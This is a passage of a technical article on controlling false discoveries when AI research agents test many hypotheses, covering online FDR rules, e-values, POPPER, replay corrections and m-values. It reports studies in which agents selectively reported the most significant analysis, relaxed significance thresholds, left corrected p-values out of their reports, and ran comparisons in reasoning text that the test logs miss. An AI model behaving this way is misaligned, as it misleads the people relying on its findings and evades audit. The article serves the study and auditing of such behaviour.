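| 4 | Polynomial boundary | 0.32 | 0.00290 | No | 0.0888 |
| 5 | Fewer measurements | 0.14 | 0.00093 | No | 0.0879 |

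The first threshold is $0.0535 \times 0.005 = 0.00027$. After the first discovery, the second threshold is $0.0116 \times 0.005 + 0.0535 \times 0.045 = 0.00247$, about nine times as high. The threshold falls again after the second test, which yields no discovery. An agent that compared every p-value with 0.05 would also have claimed that rescaling helps.

A Bonferroni correction for five tests would accept the same two results, but with a threshold of 0.01 for every test. LORD is much stricter here because it has to allow for tests that may never happen. Sargsyan's $\gamma$ sequence assigns only 38% of its total to the first 10,000 tests and leaves the rest for later ones, which few agents will run. Robertson and colleagues recommend capping the number of tests where possible and dividing the whole budget among them, which increases power. A harness can easily enforce such a cap.

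The order of the tests matters too. If the agent had tried rescaling first, the threshold for the RBF kernel would have been 0.00006, and its p-value of 0.00009 would have been too high. An agent should therefore test its most promising ideas first. Javanmard and Montanari found that with a good ordering, online rules can have higher power than batch corrections when few effects are real.

LORD++ is a less strict version. It adds $\alpha - W_0$ to the error budget for the first discovery but the full $\alpha$ for each later one, which raises the fourth threshold in the table from 0.0029 to 0.0032. The first addition has to be smaller because the FDR divides by $\max(R,1)$, which is 1 whether the agent has made one discovery or none.

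*SAFFRON* (2018) introduced a rule that also estimates how many of the tested hypotheses are truly null. It charges only for tests whose p-value exceeds a cutoff, usually 0.5, and in return halves both the initial budget and the amount added back after each discovery. True nulls give a p-value above 0.5 about half the time and strong real effects almost never do, so the rule charges an agent with good hypotheses for few of its tests. In simulations of 1,000 tests by Robertson and colleagues, SAFFRON had more power than LORD++ once more than about 5% of the hypotheses were real.

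### What the budget costs in missed effects

Sargsyan simulated 2,000 tests in sequence, 10% of them on real effects, and averaged the results over 100 runs. Testing each hypothesis at 0.05 gave an FDR of 41%. LORD reduced it to 1.1%, well below the target of 5%, but power fell from 64% to 29%. In an average run, uncorrected testing would yield about 128 true positives and 90 false positives, compared with about 58 and fewer than one under LORD.

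Much of that loss would occur under any correction. With Sargsyan's distributions of p-values, a Bonferroni correction for 2,000 tests would find about 20% of the real effects, and Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure would find about 40%. The drop from 40% to 29% is roughly the loss from deciding immediately instead of waiting until the end. That loss seems reasonable if the agent uses each discovery to choose its next experiments, but needless if nobody acts on the results before the final report.

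The simulation drew every p-value independently and drew the p-values for true nulls from the correct distribution. It therefore shows that the rule works when its assumptions hold, but an agent can easily break them.

### Do agents meet the conditions?

LORD needs valid p-values. When Sargsyan ran the wine example on real data, the original test compared classifiers across thirty overlapping splits of the data as if the splits were independent. It gave p-values below 0.0001 for three of the five changes, and all three passed LORD's thresholds. A valid test on separate data gave p-values between 0.13 and 1, so none of the five passed. In a separate check with no real differences, the faulty test was significant at the 0.05 level 37% of the time, compared with 4.9% for the valid one. Robertson and colleagues show that small errors do less harm. If no p-value is too small by more than a factor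 of $1+\varepsilon$, in the sense that $\Pr(P \le x) \le x(1+\varepsilon)$, then the FDR is at most $\alpha(1+\varepsilon)$.

Each threshold must also depend only on earlier results. A harness can guarantee this by calculating the threshold itself, as Sargsyan's does. The user also has to fix $W_0$ and the $\gamma$ sequence in advance, because someone who has seen the p-values could pick a $W_0$ that lets a favored result pass. For example, if the agent had tried rescaling first, increasing $W_0$ from 0.005 to 0.025 would have raised the second threshold to 0.00029, and the RBF kernel would have passed.

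Independence is the hardest condition for an agent to meet. The proof that LORD controls the FDR requires the p-values of true nulls to be independent of all the others. The weaker mFDR guarantee only requires that earlier decisions do not make a false positive more likely than the threshold allows. Tests on one dataset can break both requirements. Suppose that, by chance, the patients who received the burn drug had milder burns. Scarring, pain and itching will all look better in the treated group. A false positive for scarring then raises the threshold for the next test, which is likely to produce another false positive if it uses the same patients. The agent also chooses its next test based on what it has just seen, so it will probably test outcomes that look better by chance.

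*Online False Discovery Rate Control for LORD & SAFFRON* (2021) proves that both rules still control the FDR when dependence between tests is positive and local, meaning roughly that it is confined to tests near one another in the sequence. An agent's tests on one dataset don't meet this condition, because the hundredth uses the same patients as the first. Robertson and colleagues also cite simulations with test statistics correlated at 0.5 or −0.5. LORD++ kept the FDR within its target, but SAFFRON exceeded its target in two-sided tests when few effects were real, and the excess could grow as the number of tests rose from 100 to 1,000. These simulations are somewhat reassuring about LORD++, but they did not include an analyst who picks each hypothesis after seeing the previous result.

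Sargsyan restores independence by giving each hypothesis its own part of the validation data, assigned before testing starts. The smaller samples reduce each test's power. If 200 patients give 80% power at 0.05, dividing them among ten hypotheses leaves 20 patients each and about 14% power, even before LORD lowers the threshold. The approach works better with plenty of data. On an artificial task with about 720 validation examples per hypothesis, Sargsyan's system found all three real improvements and accepted neither of the two useless changes.

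### E-values

Another way to deal with dependence is to replace the p-value with an e-value, a non-negative number calculated from the data whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It works like the payout from a one-dollar bet against the null at fair odds. If the null is true, the chance of a payout of \$20 or more is at most 1 in 20, since otherwise the average would exceed \$1. An e-value of $1/\alpha$ or more is therefore significant at level $\alpha$.

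Any valid p-value can become an e-value. One common conversion is

$$e = \frac{1}{2\sqrt{p}},$$

which turns 0.05 into 2.2 and 0.01 into 5. Reaching 20 takes a p-value of 0.000625, so the conversion discards a good deal of evidence. A test that produces an e-value directly, such as a ratio of the data's likelihood under two fully specified hypotheses, avoids this loss.

E-values are much easier to combine than p-values. The average of several e-values is an e-value, however they depend on each other. Their product is an e-value if each one has an expected value of at most 1 given everything that came before.

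Xu and Ramdas's e-LOND uses e-values to control the FDR online without requiring independence. If the agent has made $R_{t-1}$ discoveries before test $t$, the rule accepts a result when

$$E_t \ge \frac{1}{\alpha_t}, \qquad \alpha_t = \alpha\,\gamma_t\,(R_{t-1}+1).$$

The proof bounds how much each test can add to the false share of the final list. A false discovery at test $t$ adds $1/R$, where $R$ is the final number of discoveries. It can occur only if $\alpha_t E_t \ge 1$, so its contribution is at most $\alpha_t E_t / R$. The final list then contains at least $R_{t-1}+1$ discoveries, so the contribution is at most $\alpha\gamma_t E_t$. The average of $E_t$ is at most 1 and the $\gamma$ values add up to 1, so the expected false share is at most $\alpha$, whether or not the tests are independent.

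This protection makes discoveries harder. If the user limits the agent to ten tests with equal shares, the first discovery needs an e-value of 200, or a p-value of 0.000006 converted to an e-value. A Bonferroni threshold of 0.005 for the same ten tests also holds under any dependence and is far easier to reach. e-LOND therefore has little to offer an agent with a fixed limit and ordinary p-values. It makes more sense for long sequences of tests that produce e-values directly.

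*e-GAI* (2025) adapts other online rules to e-values. Its version of SAFFRON never adds to the total error budget after a discovery. The original does, but it relies on independent p-values. Without these additions, an agent also has no reason to test effects it already knows to be real just to increase its budget.

None of these rules helps if the agent chooses a hypothesis after looking at the data that will test it. If an agent compares ten outcomes and tests only the most promising, it in effect reports the largest of ten e-values. Under the null, each e-value averages at most 1, but the largest can average up to 10.

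### Tests that remain valid at any stopping time

An agent that repeats the scarring comparison every week may also stop as soon as the result is significant. With ten equally spaced tests, each at the 0.05 level, the chance of a false positive is about 19%.

An anytime-valid p-value solves this problem. It keeps the guarantee $\Pr(P \le x) \le x$ no matter when the agent stops, even if the decision to stop depends on the results. The agent can build such a test by multiplying together e-values from new patients as they arrive. If the drug does nothing, the chance that the product ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The agent can check the results every week or every hour, and the whole series of checks counts as one test.

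Robertson and colleagues describe how to combine an anytime-valid test with an online procedure such as LORD. The test handles repeated looks at one hypothesis, and the procedure counts the result against an error budget that covers all the hypotheses. The agent still needs new data for each look. A finished dataset provides none, and rerunning the analysis with other covariates isn't a new look at the same test.

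### POPPER

Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, use e-values in an agent system called POPPER. The system takes one broad hypothesis and tries to refute its opposite, the null hypothesis, in a series of narrower tests:

1. A design agent proposes a measurable consequence of the hypothesis and a test of it. The agent sees the names and descriptions of the available data and the earlier p-values, but not the data themselves.
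2. A language model checks whether the test is relevant. If the main null hypothesis is true, the null hypothesis of the narrower test must be true as well.
3. An execution agent writes and runs the analysis and returns a p-value.
4. The system converts the p-value to an e-value and multiplies it by the earlier ones. It accepts the hypothesis if the product reaches $1/\alpha$, and otherwise designs another test, up to a fixed limit.

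In one example, the hypothesis is that the gene ZAP70 regulates production of interleukin-2, a protein that immune cells use as a signal. A test of physical interactions between proteins gives $p = 1$, so the running product is 0.5. A test of whether the relevant genes are active in the same tissues gives $p = 0.0088$ and raises the product to 2.67. The next analysis produces no p-value. A test of rare mutations then gives $p = 0.00047$, and the product reaches 30.8, well above the system's threshold of 10 at $\alpha = 0.1$. Judging by that final figure, the failed analysis also halved the product. The system therefore charges for unhelpful tests by reducing the accumulated evidence, and any p-value above 0.25 lowers the product.

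The researchers measured false positives by randomly shuffling the columns of real datasets, which removes any true relationship between them. They used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, long since superseded, on three sets of hypotheses. The false-positive rates were 10.3%, 8.2% and 8.5% against a target of 10%, and power was between 58% and 64%. When they replaced the e-values with Fisher's method, an older way of combining p-values that assumes they are independent, the false-positive rates rose to between 17% and 31%.

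These results depend heavily on the language model's judgement. Without the relevance check, the false-positive rate reached 34% on one set, because the system refuted null hypotheses that had little to do with the main one. With the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, the rate on that set was 78%. Misinterpreted p-values were the most common cause of the failures that Huang and colleagues analysed, at 36%. The e-value formula is the same in every case, so a proof about it gives little assurance about a system whose model misinterprets the tests.

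The design agent does not see the data, which protects its choice of hypothesis. The execution agent does see the data and chooses a statistical test partly based on their distribution. This could make a p-value invalid, in the way Gelman and Loken describe, before it is entered into the formula. Shuffled columns are also an easy test in one respect, because they contain no confounding. In real data, two variables can be strongly correlated even when the hypothesis that one causes the other is false.

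POPPER limits the error for each broad hypothesis separately. If a research agent submitted 100 false hypotheses at $\alpha = 0.1$, the system could accept about ten. Huang and colleagues leave controlling the FDR to future work. One could extend POPPER by passing the final product for each hypothesis to e-LOND, since that product is an e-value.

### Using an online rule to steer the search

*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) uses SAFFRON for a more modest purpose. Its system compares a language model with a modified version to find the modification's side effects. For each group of related prompts, one model reads about twenty pairs of responses and describes a difference. A second model then scores how well each held-out response fits the description, without being told which version wrote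 it. A statistical test shows whether the scores separate the two versions.

The system can keep a running list of differences that pass SAFFRON. After every ten, it summarizes the themes on the list and prompts the first model to look for something new. The system cannot leave the correction until the end, because the list affects what it tests next. The reported results use the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure on the held-out tests.

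This division makes sense because a false positive on the running list does little harm. It only steers the search away from a theme that hasn't really been covered, and the final report doesn't depend on SAFFRON's decisions. Each hypothesis also has its own held-out prompts, so the tests share less data than repeated analyses of one dataset would. When the researchers compared a model with a version trained to forget the Harry Potter books, none of the 135 proposed differences on personality prompts survived the correction. A version trained on another model's reasoning showed 108 on the same prompts.

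### A proposal from Netflix

Lindon, who works at Netflix, proposes a design for agents that run their own experiments. It builds on canary tests, in which a company releases new software to a small random group of devices and watches for problems. If a measure such as loading time gets worse, an agent could read the code changes, guess which one caused the problem, edit it and run another canary test.

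Lindon's design controls errors at three levels. Within a test, anytime-valid methods let the agent stop as soon as the evidence is clear. A single canary may track hundreds of measures, so the design corrects across them with e-BH, a version of Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure for e-values that works under any dependence between the measures. With 200 measures and a target of 5%, e-BH requires an e-value of at least 4,000 for a single discovery, but only 400 each for ten discoveries. An online FDR rule covers the agent's whole sequence of hypotheses. Lindon argues that without this rule, false discoveries would lead the agent to further hypotheses based on noise.

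An agent that runs new randomized experiments meets the conditions for online control much better than one that keeps reanalysing a finished dataset, because each hypothesis gets fresh data. But Lindon gives no results for the proposal and does not specify how the correction across measures would feed into the budget for hypotheses. One way is to average the e-values of all the measures in a canary. The average is a valid e-value for the null hypothesis that the new code affected none of the measures, and the harness could charge it to the budget as a single test.

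## Analyses the agent would have run on other data

The corrections described so far are based on the tests an agent actually ran. The chance of a false positive also depends on the tests the agent would have run if the data had looked different, which even a complete log does not include.

A p-value describes what would happen in repeated samples, so if a researcher chose the test after looking at the data, the calculation has to repeat that choice in every sample. Gelman and Loken therefore argue that anyone who uses p-values has already accepted reasoning about what researchers would have done with other data, though they concede that it may seem unfair to criticise researchers on that basis.

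The problem can arise even when a researcher had a hypothesis before seeing the data. In 2011, the psychologist Bem reported that students beat chance at predicting where erotic images would appear on a screen, and he later said that he had the hypothesis beforehand. Gelman and Loken accept his account, but note that a score significantly below chance would also have fit his theory, because he could have said that arousal interfered with the students' powers. A log of only the test he reported would not show that alternative.

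### Eleven tests and 1,024 choices

Suppose the burn data include ten patient measurements that are unrelated to healing time and to one another. An agent tests each measurement against healing time. It then puts the measurements on the same scale and builds a risk score by adding those that went with slower healing and subtracting those that went with faster healing. It tests this score on the same patients.

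Let $z_j$ be the test statistic for measurement $j$. With plenty of patients, each $z_j$ follows a standard normal distribution, and the statistic for the score is very nearly

$$T = \frac{|z_1| + |z_2| + \dots + |z_{10}|}{\sqrt{10}}.$$

The absolute values appear because the agent gave each measurement whichever sign raised the score. Each $|z_j|$ averages 0.80, so $T$ averages $0.80 \times \sqrt{10}$, or about 2.5, whereas a valid statistic would average zero. The score is significant at 0.05 about 82% of the time, although it is entirely noise.

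The log lists eleven tests. A Bonferroni correction for all eleven lowers the threshold to 0.0045, but the score still passes about 30% of the time. The correction fails because the agent used the ten earlier results to pick the best of $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ patterns of plus and minus signs, without having to test the others.

Correcting for all 1,024 patterns would reduce the pass rate to about 1%, which is stricter than necessary because the patterns overlap. A threshold of about 0.00036 would give the intended 5%. Bonferroni would set that threshold for about 140 tests, a number that can't be found by counting the log entries.

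The problem grows with the number of measurements. With 100 measurements, $T$ averages 8, while a Bonferroni correction for the 101 logged tests requires only about 3.5. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) describes the same pattern, in which a scientist tests a series of weak hypotheses and combines them into a strong one that fits only the data at hand. According to *Calibrating Noise to Variance in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017), if an analyst fixes the questions in advance, the data needed for a given accuracy grow with the logarithm of the number of questions. If each question can depend on earlier answers, the data needed can grow in direct proportion to the number of questions, as if each one needed a fresh sample.

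Standard theory does not cover this case. It assumes that analysts choose their hypotheses before data collection begins, as Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014) point out in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*.

The risk score is easy to correct because the agent's rule is simple. An auditor can shuffle the healing times among patients, choose the signs again on each shuffled dataset, and see how often the new score does as well as the original. The shuffling procedure for logged tests would not work here because it keeps the original signs. A real agent's rule is hidden inside a language model, but the auditor can still rerun the agent on each shuffled dataset.

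### The selection multiplier

Gunsilius and colleagues use such reruns to measure how strongly an agent's choice of analysis depends on the result. In their example, an agent reports one of two analyses. It reports the first with probability $1-p$, where $p$ is that analysis's p-value, and otherwise reports the second, so the first is more likely to be reported when its p-value is small.

If there is no effect, $p$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the agent reports the first analysis half the time. Among the runs in which it does so, the chance of a p-value of $u$ or less is

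$$\frac{\int_0^u (1-t)\,dt}{1/2} = 2u - u^2.$$

The probability $2u - u^2$ is 0.0975 at $u = 0.05$, so a test that should reject 5% of the time rejects 9.75% of the time. Replacing $p$ with $2p - p^2$ restores the guarantee. For example, a reported p-value of 0.03 becomes 0.059.

For any other agent, the same reasoning gives a corrected p-value of $p\,\lambda(p)$, where the selection multiplier is

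$$\lambda(u) = \frac{\Pr(\text{agent reports this analysis} \mid \text{its p-value is at most } u)}{\Pr(\text{agent reports this analysis})}.$$

In the two-analysis example, $\lambda(u) = 2-u$. An agent that would have reported the same analysis whatever the result has a multiplier of 1 and needs no correction, however many other tests it ran. If an agent reports an analysis mainly when it is significant, the multiplier can be 20 or more.

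### Replaying the agent on subsamples

The auditor cannot observe these probabilities directly, but can estimate them in five steps:

1. Draw many random subsamples of the original data, each containing, say, a tenth of the patients.
2. Run the code of the reported analysis on every subsample. Sort the subsamples by whether the p-value is at most the reported one (favourable) or larger (unfavourable).
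3. Restart the agent with its original prompt on some subsamples of each kind, and let it choose an analysis from scratch.
4. Have each new agent state its statistical model and null hypothesis, then show it the original agent's statement and ask whether the two match.
5. Calculate the share of matches among the favourable subsamples, $a_1$, and among the unfavourable ones, $a_0$.

The corrected p-value is then

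$$p_{\text{sel}} = \frac{p\,a_1}{p\,a_1 + (1-p)\,a_0}.$$

The subsamples contain no repeated patients. Nearly every ordinary bootstrap dataset would contain duplicates, and an agent that noticed them might behave differently. In early trials, agents noticed that the codebook's figures disagreed with the subsample and spent part of the analysis trying to reconcile them, so Gunsilius and colleagues began updating the codebook as well.

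Rerunning the code is quick, but choosing an analysis took an agent up to 157,000 times as long. The researchers therefore sort the subsamples into two groups before replaying anything. They use a small pilot to decide how to divide the replays between the groups, which reduced the number needed for a given precision by a factor of three to five.

In one application, they told OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna that a pro-immigration think tank wanted the most compelling finding from the survey of welfare attitudes that human teams had analysed. The agent ran the same regression on six attitudes and reported the one with the clearest negative estimate, that people in countries with more immigrants were less supportive of government help for the unemployed ($p = 0.0123$). When replayed, it chose this analysis on 79 of 500 favourable subsamples and 32 of 500 unfavourable ones. The corrected p-value is

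$$\frac{0.0123 \times 0.158}{0.0123 \times 0.158 + 0.9877 \times 0.064} = 0.030,$$

which is about 2.4 times the original and still significant.

A Bonferroni correction for the six logged regressions would raise the p-value to 0.074, and the finding would no longer be significant. That correction allows for an agent that always reports the smallest of six p-values, but the replays suggest that this agent's choice depended less on the result. The replay figure also has a weakness, because the theory behind the method assumes a large sample and subsamples that are a small fraction of it, while the data cover only 46 countries and each subsample kept 16 of them.

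### Results with and without real effects

The main simulation used an imaginary trial of an employment programme with 2,000 participants. The trial recorded nine outcomes, such as earnings and psychological distress, at 6 and 12 months, and the programme affected none of them. Gunsilius and colleagues asked each agent for one "compelling, defensible finding" to motivate the team's next study. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result in 54% of the datasets, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 74%, GPT-6.1-Sol in 88% and GPT-6-Luna in 98%.

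If the 18 outcome measures were independent, testing each one once would produce at least one false positive 60% of the time. The higher rates therefore suggest that agents also searched through subgroups and regression specifications, both of which the prompt left open.

The researchers applied the replay correction to GPT-6-Luna, the agent with the most false findings. They also tested it on data from three published studies. In two, they shuffled who had received the treatment, and in the third they added a treatment that never took place. Because a limited number of replays gives an uncertain estimate of the corrected p-value, they counted a result as significant only if the upper 95% confidence bound on that p-value was below 0.05.

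| Data | Datasets | Significant as reported | Significant after replay | Significant with a test fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated trial, no effects | 99 | 98% | 5.1% | about 5% |
| Real studies, placebo treatment | 102 | 97% | 5.9% | about 5% |
| Simulated trial, employment up 6.2 points | 99 | 100% | 49.5% | 78.8% |
| Simulated trial, employment up 9.6 points | 99 | 100% | 87.9% | 99.0% |

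This is a large improvement, but the corrected error rates are rough. In the first row, 5.1% is five of 99 datasets, so the true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 11%. In another 19 of the 99, the agent never chose the original analysis again in 640 replays, so the correction has no estimate and the method treats the finding as not significant. Some of the protection therefore comes from findings that the method could not assess.

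Power drops considerably for the smaller effect, and the correction accounts for only part of the drop. In 12 of the 99 datasets, the agent reported an outcome that the programme did not affect. The agents' chosen analyses would have given a significant result 67.9% of the time on new data, so the correction itself lowers power by about 18 percentage points.

### Why the agents' own corrections failed

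Most of these agents corrected for multiple testing. In the simulated trial, Sol and the two Claude models corrected nearly all of their significant findings, for a median of more than 300 tests, while Luna corrected 58%. But the agents still presented false findings as their main results. The p-value an agent returned as its finding was never the corrected one, and the opening of its written report gave the corrected p-value for only 7% to 25% of significant findings.

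A harness could solve that problem by applying the correction itself. It would still have to decide how many tests to correct for, and the agent's count depends on the data. To show this, Gunsilius and colleagues asked agents for the most statistically compelling finding they could justify using data from Card and Krueger's 1994 paper, which compared fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and Pennsylvania before and after New Jersey raised its minimum wage. Sol reported a significant effect on employment ($p = 0.027$), counted 26 specifications and applied Holm's correction, which raised the p-value to 0.70.

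On subsamples of the same data, Sol's count ranged from 6 to 194. When the researchers shuffled which restaurants faced the higher wage, it ranged from 12 to 1,252. Between 25% and 36% of the replays settled on an analysis outside the original 26. A valid family would have to include every analysis the agent might report on any dataset, which means at least 129, judging by the replays. The list of 26 was therefore too short to guarantee a valid correction, even though correcting for it was enough to make the finding non-significant. Replay gave a corrected p-value of 0.053, just short of significance.

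Even a complete family fixed in advance measures something different from the multiplier. Suppose it contains $K$ analyses, none with a real effect, and write $\lambda_q$ for the multiplier of analysis $q$. Multiplying $\lambda_q$ by the probability of reporting $q$ leaves only the top of the fraction that defines it, which cannot exceed 1. Adding up over the family gives

$$\sum_{q} \Pr(\text{agent reports } q)\,\lambda_q(u) \le K.$$

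Bonferroni's factor $K$ is thus an upper limit on the average multiplier. It is too large for an analysis that the agent would have reported anyway, but it can be too small for one that the agent rarely reports unless it is significant.

In the minimum wage study, Claude Sonnet 5.5 came close to the first case. It mentioned having looked at about 30 results and declined to lead with the smallest p-value, and its multiplier was almost exactly 1. A correction for 30 tests would have penalised it for a search that apparently did not affect which result it reported. The agent recognised the dataset in 18.7% of its logs, which might explain its restraint, but the multiplier was still 1.01 after the researchers disguised the data. The same model reported false findings in 74% of the simulated trials, so good behaviour on one task does not reliably predict good behaviour on another.

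### The m-value

Where replay keeps the prompt fixed and varies the data, Miao and colleagues keep the data fixed and vary the analysis. Their m-value, short for multiverse value, measures how unusual a reported result is among the results of other reasonable analyses of the same dataset. If $t_0$ is the reported statistic and $T(A)$ is the statistic from an analysis $A$ drawn at random from some distribution $\Pi$ of reasonable analyses,

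$$m = 2\min\bigl\{\Pr_{A \sim \Pi}[T(A) \le t_0],\ \Pr_{A \sim \Pi}[T(A) \ge t_0]\bigr\}.$$

If 2% of reasonable analyses give a result at least as high as the reported one, the m-value is 0.04. Someone who picked an analysis at random from $\Pi$ would get an m-value below 0.05 only 5% of the time.

Computing an m-value requires a large collection of reasonable analyses, which human researchers rarely record. The Agentic Bootstrap uses agents to generate this collection. A language model writes personas with opposing beliefs, plus a neutral one, and several agents with each persona explore the data while software logs every specification they fit. Another model reviews the specifications and discards those with serious errors. The remaining specifications are used in place of $\Pi$, and the m-value of any published result depends on where that result falls among them.

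Sixty agents produced about 6,000 specifications for the question about immigration and welfare, and 4,392 passed the review. The middle 95% of their z-statistics ranged from −5.3 to 2.9, so the same data could support a strongly significant negative effect or a significant positive one. The middle 95% of effect estimates spanned a range about 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval, so the choice of analysis mattered more than sampling error.

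Miao and colleagues then calculated m-values for 897 specifications reported by the human teams. If the teams had chosen at random from the agents' collection, 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5% did. The share was 40% among the significant human results, compared with 16.7% among the agents' own significant results. The researchers see these results as consistent with substantial selective reporting. The differences could also arise because people analyse data differently from agents, since about a fifth of the human specifications used methods that the agents never tried.

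A result's p-value and m-value can easily be very different. One human team reported a z-statistic of −12.2, which gives a minuscule p-value, but the m-value was 0.03. The result would be very surprising if the analysis had been fixed in advance and there was no effect, but few other reasonable analyses of the data came out so strongly negative. Such a result may depend on one particular choice, but it could also come from the one analyst who handled a difficulty correctly.

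A large m-value gives little assurance that an effect exists. If the patients who received the burn drug happened to have milder burns, most analyses would show a benefit, and a report of that benefit would look typical. Gunsilius and colleagues calculated an m-value of 0.23 for GPT-6-Luna's finding about support for the unemployed, so the finding was unremarkable among 811 analyses by agents with different views. But the replays showed that the agent was more likely to report the result when it was significant.

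### What these methods require

The m-value is only as reliable as the collection of analyses behind it. Gunsilius and colleagues note that adding an extremely anti-immigration persona could make a strongly negative result look ordinary, even though the data and the result stayed the same. Personas also seem to affect newer models much less. When the researchers repeated the immigration experiment, Sonnet 4.6 agents' results again favoured their personas' views, but no Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6-Luna agent reported a significant result in favour of its persona's view. Opposing personas may therefore no longer lead agents to run different kinds of analyses. The choice of model mattered less in the original work, where a collection built with GPT-5.4 agreed with the first one on 93% of the human results that fell below 0.05.

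Replay doesn't require such a collection, but it costs more. Miao and colleagues paid about $100 for a collection that can be used to assess every published result on the question. At their cost of $1.68 per run, the 640 replays used to compute one corrected p-value in the simulated trial would cost over $1,000.

The number of replays needed is also a problem when the agent has many analyses to choose from. In the risk score example, an agent working on fresh noise would produce any given pattern of signs about once in 1,024 runs, so almost no replay would match. The theory excludes analyses whose chance of selection shrinks towards zero. Matches are more likely with a narrow prompt than with "find me something interesting".

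Gunsilius and colleagues also have to assume that the agent's code calculates the p-value correctly, that the agent truthfully states the model and null hypothesis, and that it judges matches correctly. In the minimum wage study, they had the stronger Sol model check Luna's matches, which helps with matching mistakes but still relies on what each agent declared.

Another assumption is that the agent selects on subsamples much as it does on the full data. An agent might respond to a pattern that is visible among 2,000 participants but not among 200, and the replays would then underestimate the correction. More replays would not fix this. The subsamples also come from a dataset that led the agent to choose this analysis in the first place, so they may favour it too. Gunsilius and colleagues prove that this changes the probability of any choice by at most

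$$\sqrt{\frac{m}{2n}\log\frac{1}{\rho}},$$

where $m/n$ is the fraction of the data in each subsample and $\rho$ is the agent's overall chance of choosing the analysis. For subsamples of a tenth and an analysis chosen 10% of the time, the limit is 0.34. The actual distortion is probably much smaller, but a limit that loose makes the simulations more persuasive than the theorem at realistic sample sizes.

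Finally, the user must write the prompt without looking at the data and not change it afterward. If a user reads the first report and asks the agent to try again without the older patients, the choice of analysis now depends partly on the user. An auditor can replay the second prompt but can't know what the user would have typed after a different first report.

### What a log adds to replay

Readers can check this last condition in the log, which records the user's messages and the results that preceded them. If a new instruction follows a disappointing p-value, replaying the agent will not account for the whole search.

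An auditor can also use the logged code to check the agent's account. If an agent declares that it analysed all patients but its code drops twenty of them, the auditor can correct the declaration before counting matches. Gunsilius and colleagues searched the logs of all 24,542 sessions on the three published studies for signs that an agent had recognised the source, such as a mention of its title or authors, and found none.

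A multiplier measures how much the agent's choice depended on the results, and the log helps explain how. In the minimum wage study, 97.9% of the replayed agents ran an analysis before writing any script for the final one. The researchers reran the agents' final code with other options and found that significance depended largely on two decisions, how to measure employment and whether to adjust for the restaurant chain. Agents chose each option between 2 and 12.6 times as often when it gave the most significant result. Their stated reasons would have been less informative. After its first regression in the immigration study, Luna described the remaining ones as a "breadth check" that would not change its model, then reported the outcome with the clearest result.

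If no replay matches the original analysis, the auditor can still use the log to correct for the recorded tests, provided the result is reported as a correction for those tests alone. For the risk score, the log entry for the eleventh test would contain the code that assigned the signs. The auditor could see from this code that the agent had taken the signs from the first ten results, and could then shuffle the data and repeat the whole procedure.

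## Tests done in reasoning text or in unlogged code

An auditor can reconstruct the search behind the risk score because the agent wrote code for it, but an agent can also search without writing code. Most current models write intermediate reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they call a tool or answer. A model can decide in that text, or without writing anything, which of several differences looks significant.

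### Twelve subgroups and one logged test

Suppose a larger burn trial has 1,200 patients, and the agent wants to know whether the drug's effect varies with age and burn depth. Its code sorts the patients into twelve groups and prints how many days sooner the treated patients healed, with the standard error in brackets:

| Age | Shallow burns | Medium burns | Deep burns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 0.4 (0.9) | −0.7 (1.1) | 1.2 (1.5) |
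| 30–49 | −0.3 (0.8) | 1.0 (1.0) | 3.4 (1.4) |
| 50–69 | 0.9 (0.9) | −1.3 (1.2) | 0.5 (1.6) |
| 70 and over | −0.6 (1.0) | 0.2 (1.3) | −1.9 (1.7) |

In its reasoning, the agent divides each difference by its standard error. Eleven of the ratios lie between −1.2 and 1, but the ratio for patients aged 30 to 49 with deep burns is 2.4, above the threshold of about 2 for significance at 0.05. The agent then runs a t-test on that group alone, gets $p = 0.015$, and reports that the drug helps those patients.

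The code behind the table calls no test function, so the test log has one entry, and a correction for one test leaves the threshold at 0.05. But if the drug does nothing, the chance that at least one of twelve independent differences is significant is

$$1 - 0.95^{12} = 46\%.$$

A Bonferroni correction for twelve tests lowers the threshold to 0.0042, and the finding fails.

The agent may not be trying to evade the count. It may not even divide 3.4 by 1.4, since 3.4 stands out next to 1.4 at a glance. A plot of the twelve differences with error bars would have the same effect, and Zhao and colleagues treat similar charts as tests.

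Scripts can also contain tests that aren't labeled as tests. For example, a script that cleans the data and prints a summary might include a line that divides the column of differences by the column of standard errors. If each column has twelve rows, that line computes twelve test statistics.

Other code never reaches the log in a usable form. Agents often save code in a file and then run the file by name, so the command doesn't show the analysis. In the minimum wage study by Gunsilius and colleagues, about 23.5% of the replayed agents edited the script containing their final analysis after they had begun writing up. A log that keeps only the last version of each file would lose any tests that appeared only in earlier versions. A script can also run in the background and save its results, which the agent later opens with an ordinary file-reading command.

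### What transcripts show

No published study appears to have measured how often research agents test hypotheses in their reasoning. The closest evidence comes from Gunsilius and colleagues, who had language models label the purpose of every step of 2,944 replays in the minimum wage study. One label covered comparing or ranking results, whether in code or in a message. The researchers regard their count of these steps as a lower bound, because most comparing and ranking probably happens in the models' reasoning, and OpenAI's models return only summaries of that reasoning.

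Inspecting the data, which includes reading summary statistics, made up 85% of the agents' steps in the first tenth of a session. In the immigration study, the agent ran its six regressions in code but compared them in text, writing that it had chosen its outcome because "it has the clearest negative estimate".

Agents also decide in reasoning text how much evidence is enough. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) reports that in one run, an agent given a confirmatory prompt relaxed its threshold to accept $p = 0.10$, calling the result "the largest negative point estimate".

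In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), agents tried forecasting models and then judged whether financial returns were predictable. Their verdicts had high false-positive rates, which varied by model. When the instructions named a significance level, false positives fell, but the agents also detected fewer real signals. The researchers then applied a formal test to the agents' forecasts for a held-out period instead of relying on their verdicts. This test gave a positive result in at most 5% of samples with no signal, but it detected only 25% to 28% of the commercial agents' samples in which 1% of the variation was predictable.

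### Can models do the arithmetic?

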